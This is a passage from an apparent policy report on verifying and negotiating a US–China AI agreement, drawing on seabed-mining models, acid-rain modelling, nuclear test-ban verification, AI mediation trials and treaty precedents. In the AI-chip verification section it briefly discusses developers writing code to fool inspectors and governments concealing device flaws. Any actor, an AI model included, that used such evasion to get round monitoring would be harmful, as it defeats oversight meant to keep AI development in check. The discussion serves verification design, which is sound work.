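Sebenius, who had worked on the American delegation, thought people trusted the model because it fit the talks awkwardly. In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), he pointed out that the American tax system was built into it, which suggested that nobody had designed it to influence the treaty. Some delegates still questioned it, for example because it assumed that nodules were 2.8 percent metal when newer studies suggested 2.4 percent.

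Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, wrote that the model had helped bring consensus. Nyhart was judging his own work, but Koh's memorandum, written during the talks, supports the narrower claim that the experts needed common figures. Nyhart and Samarasan recommended that negotiators build such models together to expose unrealistic private assumptions. That advice does not fit well with Sebenius's explanation, and they said it was not based on research findings.

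The negotiators agreed on payments, but the Reagan administration still refused to sign the seabed convention, objecting among other things to compulsory transfers of mining technology and to how the Authority would make decisions. A 1994 agreement then dropped most of the detailed payment terms. Sebenius had already warned in *The computer as mediator*, a study of four negotiations, that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. The International Seabed Authority (2019) has since compared payment options again, using an MIT model. The model assumed that a mine would need a return of 17 to 18 percent to be worth opening, so even Norway's compromise may have required miners to pay too much.

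### Acid rain and unequal cuts

In 1985, 21 countries, nearly all of them European, agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent by 1993. Sulphur from power stations was making rain acidic and damaging lakes and forests, often in other countries. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments took this first step without a model that combined emissions, costs and damage.

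An equal percentage cut is simple, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 tonnes, and a lake receives 40 percent of A's sulphur and 10 percent of B's. If both cut emissions by 30 percent, they remove 60 tonnes and the lake receives 15 tonnes less. A could achieve the same reduction in the lake on its own by cutting 37.5 tonnes. That is over a third cheaper if every tonne costs the same to remove, but A pays for all of it.

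The RAINS model did this kind of calculation for the whole of Europe. Researchers built it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna that the American and Soviet academies of science had founded with others in 1972. The model estimated each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, and where the wind would carry the sulphur. It then compared the sulphur reaching each area with that area's critical load, the most its soil and water could take without damage. According to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*, negotiators extensively used the model's "optimization mode", which searches for the cheapest set of national cuts that meets an environmental target.

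The 1994 Oslo sulphur protocol replaced the equal cut with national limits. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83 percent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35 percent. Governments still bargained over the model's results. They aimed to close only 60 percent of the gap between actual pollution and the critical loads, and Britain accepted an 80 percent cut but got until 2010 to make it.

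IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and says governments couldn't have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like it. The institute has an interest in making these claims. The different national limits are better evidence that such a model was needed, because it is hard to see how negotiators would have arrived at them without this kind of calculation.

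The model also drew on years of shared measurement. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, credits the scientific bodies within the air pollution convention, where scientists and officials continuously exchanged information and came to trust each other. Even so, countries that had acted early on acid rain already had the technology and the models, while latecomers such as Spain tended to see the agreed policy as a constraint.

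### Seven inspections or three

The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in March 1958 and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had not yet decided on a halt of their own when they agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to hold a conference of scientists on detecting tests. The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article by Scoville in the CIA's internal journal, describes a single Western team facing four delegations from the Soviet bloc.

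The scientists agreed that about 170 control posts around the world, plus some ships, could detect underground explosions as small as about five kilotons. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes of that size would still look suspicious each year, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began.

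The seismic estimates relied heavily on one American underground explosion in 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more, and their signals were weaker and harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had expected. In January 1959 the United States announced that the network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. American scientists then calculated that a country could make an explosion's seismic signal up to 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern.

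Soviet officials saw the new figures as an American excuse for abandoning an agreed report. When experts from the two sides met again in late 1959, they couldn't agree on a joint conclusion and accused each other of bad science. The new data was genuine, but it came only from American tests, and it helped American officials who had opposed a ban from the start.

The argument then shifted to how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The American side at first wanted this to depend on the number of unidentified events, while the Soviet Union insisted on a fixed political quota. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three visits in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, partly because new research suggested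 the Soviet Union had fewer hard-to-identify earthquakes than they had thought. The Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

Each side misunderstood how many inspections the other would accept. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that he had persuaded his government to accept three and felt humiliated when the Americans asked for more. The Americans understandably treated three as an opening bid, because Khrushchev had offered it before.

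Khrushchev considered any inspection a risky political concession. The Americans believed a ban without inspection would be easy to cheat on, and doubted the Senate would accept fewer than about seven inspections. The American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky recalled in an oral history from ADST (2016), "We would not buy any plan without on-site inspection." The two sides also never settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose it, so three thorough inspections might have been more useful than seven restricted ones.

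Better seismology could have mattered more than the quota. The table shows the chance of catching at least one secret test if a cheating country carries out five a year, inspectors choose suspicious events at random, and a visit always exposes a test.

| Suspicious events a year, including the five tests | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 percent | 31 percent |
| 20 | 60 percent | 92 percent |

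Three inspections among 20 suspicious events catch a cheat about twice as often as seven inspections among 100. Real inspectors would not choose events at random, which would raise all four figures, but a cheat could carry out only one test, which would lower them.

In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped the offer of inspections. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they had never agreed how to check for them.

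### Running the tests together

In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work on detecting underground nuclear explosions. Scientists from both Cold War alliances and from neutral countries took part. They did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable or how many inspections it needed, and they kept working through years when governments were not seriously negotiating one. They designed a system for sharing seismic data and tried it out worldwide in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

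When governments met between 1994 and 1996 to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, they therefore had a working prototype of part of the ban's monitoring network. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

Scientists outside government also helped. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear bomb at its own test site, and both sides measured each blast with their own equipment. In 1990 they agreed on detailed checks for the treaty they had signed in 1974, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and brought it into force.

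It's hard to say how much the experiment contributed, because Mikhail Gorbachev had already made Soviet policy far more open to inspection. But neither side had to take the other's data on trust, which the Soviet Union had been asked to do in 1959.

### A joint experiment on AI chips

The United States and China could run similar experiments on AI verification devices before they agree on any limit. Baker and colleagues list many unsolved technical problems, some of which would suit joint work. One is to estimate how much power a given AI task should draw on a given set of chips. Another is to find out whether a developer can write code and data that fool inspectors who repeat only part of a calculation. Scientists could study both with commercial chips and public models, which would expose few secrets.

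Baker and colleagues also describe a trade that reliable devices might allow. If Washington could check how foreign buyers used advanced chips, it could allow more sales and still protect its security, and American companies would earn more. A shared model could help with this trade as the MIT model did with mining. It could estimate the chance of a hidden training run, the number of false alarms and the value of the chips sold for each combination of inspections and export licences.

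The model would need detection rates that both governments believed. If a joint team makes 100 attempts to hide a training run and a device detects 95 of them, the true rate for attempts of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 percent, which may be precise enough for a negotiation. False alarms are harder to measure. The team would need about 3,000 months of operation without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one at each site is less than 0.1 percent a month. A hundred data centres could provide that in two and a half years, but ten test racks would take 25 years.

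Unlike an earthquake, an operator might change its behaviour to avoid detection. A government that knew of a serious flaw in a device might keep quiet during the trials so that it could use the flaw later. Good results from a joint test would therefore show only that the device withstood the attacks people had tried, which might not be the best ones available. Publishing the successful attacks would help engineers fix the flaws but would also show cheats how to exploit them.

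A bad result could harden positions, as the American data did in 1959. Negotiators might limit the damage by agreeing beforehand how the terms would change if the evidence did. For example, a lower detection rate could automatically trigger more record checks at each site. Koh's mining charge, which fell when profits did, worked on the same principle.

Neither government had announced a joint test of verification devices by early December 2026. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing involve Western organisations. A network of government AI safety institutes, including the American and British ones, has run joint tests of AI models since 2024, but China is not a member. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be a start, but testing one model doesn't show whether anyone is training another in secret.

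### What unofficial experts can offer

Unofficial meetings let specialists try out ideas their governments are not ready to propose. In 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings on nuclear weapons, suggested sealed automatic seismic stations that neither side could tamper with. That December, Khrushchev officially offered to accept three of them, though the Americans replied that the stations couldn't replace inspections.

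Several such meetings now deal with AI. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they proposed international funding for independent research on verification.

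These scientists can't commit their governments, and the governments may not listen. Informal remarks can also do harm if someone treats them as offers, as Khrushchev did with Dean's. A short written record of what each participant said, and whether anyone had authorised it, would reduce that risk.

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to being a shared study of AI risks. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and about 30 governments, including China's, nominated people to its advisory panel. The United States took part in the first edition but reportedly declined to back the second. Without American support, the report is a weaker basis for negotiations between Washington and Beijing.

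The report also summarises evidence without analysing the effects of particular treaty terms. For example, its range for algorithmic progress is too wide to show how quickly a compute cap would lose its effect. A study for negotiators could use that range to calculate how often they would have to lower each cap they were considering.

Such a study would still lack a counterpart to the critical load, which was the amount of acid a lake could tolerate before its fish died. Scientists could measure that amount, but nobody can yet say how capable an AI system can become before it is too dangerous. RAINS would therefore be harder to imitate than the MIT model, and a model of costs and detection would be more realistic than a model of the cheapest way to be safe.

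### AI as mediator and drafter

A mediator often helps by writing a single draft, asking each side to criticise it and revising it until nobody can improve it. At Camp David in 1978, where Egypt and Israel agreed on a framework for peace, American officials produced 23 drafts in 13 days, and a language model can write that many in a few minutes.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind tested this idea with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose a statement. The participants criticised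 the statement, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of four people out of 100 switching sides on an evenly divided question. The team got similar results with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

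These effects are modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system did not check facts. Participants never talked to each other, so critics doubted that they would understand their opponents as they might in a real discussion. A small minority could be badly affected by a statement and still have little influence on its wording, but the team found that the revised statements gave dissenters more weight than their numbers would suggest. None of this work compared the system with a skilled diplomat, and there appears to be no published trial with officials from rival states.

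Participants in these groups also had little reason to lie about their opinions, while a government may get better terms by exaggerating what it needs. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this incentive can prevent any mediator from securing every deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose that a seller's lowest price and a buyer's highest price are each secret and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. No rule can produce a deal every time the buyer's limit is higher, unless an outsider subsidises the deal or someone is forced to accept a loss. Even the best rule produces a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. It misses 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, though these are the least valuable and account for only 16 percent of the possible gain.

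A more capable AI mediator can't avoid this result as long as the limits stay secret and the parties can lie about them. Shared technical work can help by making some of the facts public. Once both governments know how often a camera detects cheating, neither can gain much by pretending the camera is useless.

An AI mediator would also have to keep each government's negotiating limits secret. The two governments could run an agreed model in a neutral data centre, give it their real limits and let it report only whether a deal was possible. But a government that could repeat the test with different invented limits could find the other's limit to within one point on a scale from 0 to 100 in seven runs. Both governments would have to restrict the number of runs and trust that nobody had tampered with the model.

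Agreement on wording also means less between states than it did in the British groups, whose members did not have to obey their statement, could not use force against each other and would probably never meet again. A government that accepts an AI treaty has to live with the consequences for years, while its rival might be secretly preparing to break it. If no terms would leave both sides better off than having no treaty, a mediator that finds wording both sides like will only hide the disagreement until someone tries to carry out the treaty.

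Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, want people to start building negotiation tools early. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they argue that AI progress will produce both dangers and tools for dealing with them, and that the order in which these arrive matters. Automated negotiation, for instance, might help companies and countries find an alternative to racing and commit to it. Developers could collect training data and build the software around today's models, so that the tools are ready as soon as better models appear.

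General AI progress would probably produce many of these tools anyway, so starting early might gain only a few months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a few months could be decisive when AI is advancing quickly. Another worry is that negotiation tools would help any group cooperate, including a few companies or officials who wanted to take power from everyone else.

The strongest reason to start early may be that governments are slow to trust new methods. The seismic experts had been at work for 18 years when negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994. A government that first uses an AI mediator during a crisis is unlikely to give it important information. A sensible first task would be to draft a definition of what counts as an incident for the planned US–China channel. Both governments say they want the channel, neither would have to reveal much, and officials could discard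 a bad draft.

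## What past treaties can and cannot teach

No treaty has limited a technology quite like frontier AI, so negotiators will have to borrow from agreements on other subjects. A precedent can give them wording that lawyers already understand, an obvious number or rule to settle on, and evidence of what a government has accepted before.

### Borrowed wording and obvious numbers

Governments reuse treaty language because they know what it commits them to. The 1963 test ban treaty let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". Almost the same words appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the INF Treaty. An American or Chinese lawyer can look up how governments have since used the clause.

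Borrowing only part of a provision can be misleading, though. Scher and colleagues copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections but not the rule that makes them hard to block, so the convention's record is little evidence of how their version would work.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling argued that bargaining often ends at a similarly obvious point, such as a round number, a river or an earlier agreement, because a side that gives way beyond that point has no obvious place to stop.

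The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could serve as a focal point in AI talks, as could the 10^26 in a 2025 California law. Two delegations might agree on 10^25 more easily than on 4 × 10^25, even if the second figure were better. But nobody has shown that the EU's number is a sensible threshold for a ban.

An obvious point of agreement can also favour one side for years. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan six tons of battleships for every ten of America's, and Japan had to negotiate up from that ratio in 1930.

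### Checks that both powers have accepted

The United States and China have both agreed to let outsiders check on them, though each has usually kept an exception.

| Agreement | What both accepted | American exception | Chinese exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections of chemical plants, and short-notice inspections on request | The president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security; samples may not leave the country | A declaration that nobody may misuse short-notice inspections against unrelated security interests |
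| Nuclear safeguards | International inspectors at civilian nuclear sites | Sites of direct national security significance | China chooses which sites to offer |
| Antarctic Treaty | Inspectors from other members in any part of a station at any time | None | None |
| Comprehensive test ban of 1996 | Monitoring stations on their own soil | Not ratified, so no inspections | Not ratified, so no inspections |
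| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Regular reviews of trade policy, and retaliation by the winner of a dispute | Denies that a WTO panel may judge its national security measures | Can invoke the same security clause |

The United States and China have both opened civilian industry to foreign inspectors. Their only inspection agreement without exceptions covers Antarctica, where neither may keep a military base. China has never let foreign inspectors check its nuclear forces, but the United States let Soviet and later Russian inspectors check its own for decades.

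Signing a treaty that allows inspections is also weaker evidence that a country will accept them than having accepted one. By 2025 no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested one of its short-notice inspections, so nobody knows whether the United States or China would allow one. Both joined in 1997, under different leaders and in a calmer period.

A financial agreement may be more useful to AI negotiators than anything in the table. For years China refused to let American regulators examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress then threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in August 2022 China agreed to let the regulators inspect the audit records in Hong Kong. The inspectors were foreign, the records belonged to private firms, and the work took place outside the mainland, as it might at a neutral data centre. But two weeks before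 the agreement, five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York exchange. If they left to keep their records closed, as many observers suspected, an AI agreement could lose its most sensitive sites in the same way.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Negotiators who want a precedent should also know whether it changed anything. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to answer this for treaties in general. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of these reported enough detail to combine statistically. They covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with a co-author, Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

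The team sorted the treaties into six fields. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. After governments joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, child labour tended to rise.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority could impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, this suggests that inspections alone may not be enough to make an AI agreement work.

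The review's findings may not apply directly to an AI agreement. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explain that it covered only treaties with more than two countries. That excludes SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START, the closest models for a deal between Washington and Beijing. In many of the treaties it did cover, oversight consists of a committee reading governments' reports on themselves. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some treaties have been studied too little to show whether they work. Averages can also hide successes such as the ozone treaty, which belongs to a field where treaties had no measurable effect on average.

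Smaller groups did better in the review, especially those with fewer than about five countries, perhaps because large groups water down a text until everyone can accept it. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a more recent example, the UN talks on plastics that collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. A bargain that starts with two governments would at least avoid the problem of getting many countries to agree.

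The hardest problem for all such studies is that governments choose whether to sign. Suppose 100 governments are considering a treaty that bans a chemical, and 50 of them would give up the chemical anyway. If 45 of those 50 join, along with five others, then 90 percent of members will give up the chemical, compared with 10 percent of non-members, even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance often means governments have written treaties that require little of them. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein made the related argument that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments already differed from those that didn't. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of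 International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can select willing governments and still hold them to their promise later. They also disputed von Stein's statistics.

Selection could explain part of the finding on enforcement too, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply. It could also explain why the measured effects were largest at signing and smaller later, because governments may sign when they are already about to change. Poirier, however, thinks the attention and contact during negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does.

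If the United States and China both keep their AI incident channel open for five years, this will show very little about whether they would obey a cap on training, because keeping the channel open is an easy promise to keep.

### Germs, nerve gas and refrigerants

The table compares AI with the subjects of three treaties that negotiators might want to copy.

| Feature | Biological weapons (1972) | Chemical weapons (1993) | Ozone-destroying gases (1987) | Frontier AI |
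|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible object | No: a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine laboratory | Partly: stockpiles and large plants | Yes: factories, and traces in the air | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| Few suppliers | No | No, though few plants make the most dangerous ingredients | Yes | Yes for chips, less so for models |
| Civilian value | High for the research, none for the weapons | High for many ingredients, almost none for nerve gas | High, but substitutes were coming | High, with no substitute in sight |
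| Number of actors | Any state with good laboratories | Any state with a chemical industry | Fewer than 30 main producing countries | Mainly two states and a few companies |
| Speed of change | Slow at first, fast since genetic engineering | Slow | Slow | Very fast |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and keeping germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Richard Nixon gave up the American weapons in 1969, before the treaty was signed, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

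In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but couldn't prove it, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. An AI agreement without inspections could leave a suspicion unsettled for as long, and a secret training run might not cause any visible deaths to raise suspicion in the first place.

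However, discovering cheating doesn't always end cooperation. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of a radar that the Soviet Union built in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in violation of its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. The two governments still negotiated the INF Treaty, although the Soviet Union didn't address the violation until 1989.

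The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The treaty covers any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, and inspectors use lists of specific chemicals to decide where to look first. Members can update the lists more easily than the treaty itself. In 2019 they added the family of nerve agents used in a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England.

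That combination of a broad ban and short lists would suit a fast-moving technology. But it depends on being able to separate nerve gas, which almost nobody needs, from the chemicals used in everyday plastics and medicines. Frontier models are harder to separate this way, because the same model may write software for a hospital and help an attacker.

The convention also couldn't stop a determined member. Syria joined in 2013 but later used chemical weapons again, and other members took away its vote in 2021. Egel and Vaynman point out that other countries did not follow Syria's example.

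The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the most successful of the three. It began modestly, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of five gases within about a decade. Members agreed in 1990 to phase the gases out completely, and the world has since given up nearly 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls.

Two features made joining attractive. Members had to stop buying the gases from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost much of its market. After 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and these countries also had ten more years to comply. Companies resisted less once they expected to be able to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could make some within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

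The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had made early cuts in CFC use beyond what the Montreal Protocol required, and might have done so without it. This selection problem is a weaker objection to the later and much deeper cuts, which poor countries would have found hard to make without the protocol's Multilateral Fund.

Air measurements helped show whether countries were complying with the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Even with this unusually good evidence, the increase took about six years to discover, and AI training leaves no such trace in the air.

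The Montreal Protocol's trade rules are probably the part most worth copying, since a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. The prospect of a substitute, which DuPont had in its new refrigerants, is harder to reproduce. Specialised systems for medicine or science might replace some uses of frontier models, but a developer whose whole business is general-purpose AI has no comparable product to sell.

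### New START and the present mood

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped taking part in 2023, but in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, and his government never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

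The lapse of New START suggests that precedent counts for little when leaders want something else. The United States and Russia had a finished text, familiar limits and years of experience with inspections. American officials said they wanted a better treaty that also covered China and the short-range Russian weapons New START left out. Russia has said it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. Neither has rejected limits altogether, but either can now drop them at any time.

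China refused to join nuclear talks, saying that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first. Its own arsenal has grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), but is still much smaller than theirs. Beijing could take the same position on AI chips, where it is also behind, and ask the leading country to give something up before China accepts any limit.

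In a small change, Xi's November statement before the three-way meeting in Shenzhen left out the usual demand for deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted. Trump told Fox News the same day that China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000, over half of the American military stockpile. Only Trump has described this offer, and it may have been a remark rather than a proposal.

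The meeting took no steps towards limits. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed by the promised dialogue. He pointed out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. That record is a discouraging precedent for the dialogue on AI.

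### The case against analogy

Leaders often use history badly. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how Lyndon Johnson's government decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Johnson and his advisers repeatedly compared Vietnam with Korea. From the comparison, they concluded that the stakes were high, that American troops could save the South, and that China might enter the war if they went too far. Khong argues that this explains why they escalated in steps instead of attacking harder or leaving.

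George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and that North Korea had openly invaded it, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Khong drew on psychology to explain why. People tend to choose a comparison because it is superficially similar, use it to fill in facts they don't have, and then discount evidence that it doesn't fit. Sceptics reply that leaders pick comparisons to defend decisions they have already made. Khong answers that these comparisons appear in private records as well as speeches, and that they fit the particular option Johnson chose.

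Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can mislead. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Those technologies changed armies and economies in hundreds of ways, and nobody negotiated a limit on electricity. AI also differs physically from nuclear weapons because the same chip can do permitted and forbidden work, and anyone who steals a model can copy it, unlike a bomb.

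These are good objections to treating AI as a new kind of bomb, but weaker objections to borrowing a particular method. Seals, cameras and random checks can work in a data centre even if a model is nothing like a warhead. Comparing AI to electricity could also mislead people, by suggesting that a technology with so many uses can't be dangerous enough to limit.

Negotiators will have some past case in mind whether they admit it or not, so refusing all comparisons isn't realistic. In Green's forecasting experiments, comparing several past conflicts worked somewhat better than unaided judgement.

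A lack of precedent also needn't stop governments that are frightened enough. Finke observes that when states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, they had never before voluntarily given an international body so much control. He expects that the more seriously governments take the danger, the less precedent will matter to them.

### Choosing a precedent by the clause

Negotiators can avoid much of this trouble by looking for a precedent for each clause instead of one for the whole agreement. One such clause might lower a compute cap as algorithms improve.

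1. **Describe the job without naming a technology.** The clause has to tighten a limit often, without sending the whole treaty back for approval.
2. **Look for agreements that faced the same job, including failures and obscure ones.** Famous treaties are a poor sample. Koremenos drew hers at random from the agreements that governments submit to the UN, which is a better place to start. Here the search would turn up the Montreal Protocol. Its members can tighten the limit on a gas it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone after about six months. Adding a new group of gases needed an amendment, which took over two years to enter into force. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would allow 1.7 times as much work after six months, and about 11 times as much after the longer wait.
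3. **Ask why the clause worked there.** Substitutes were arriving, so losing a vote on refrigerants was rarely a disaster.
4. **Check who accepted it, and with what exceptions.** The United States and China are both bound by these votes, but neither would be likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.
5. **Change the clause to fit, and try it on a bad case.** The treaty could lower the cap on fixed dates unless both governments agreed to stop, much as the Iran deal restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. If algorithms then stalled, the cap would keep falling for no good reason, and either government could hold the other to it. The negotiators might therefore add a floor below which the cap could not fall without a new agreement.
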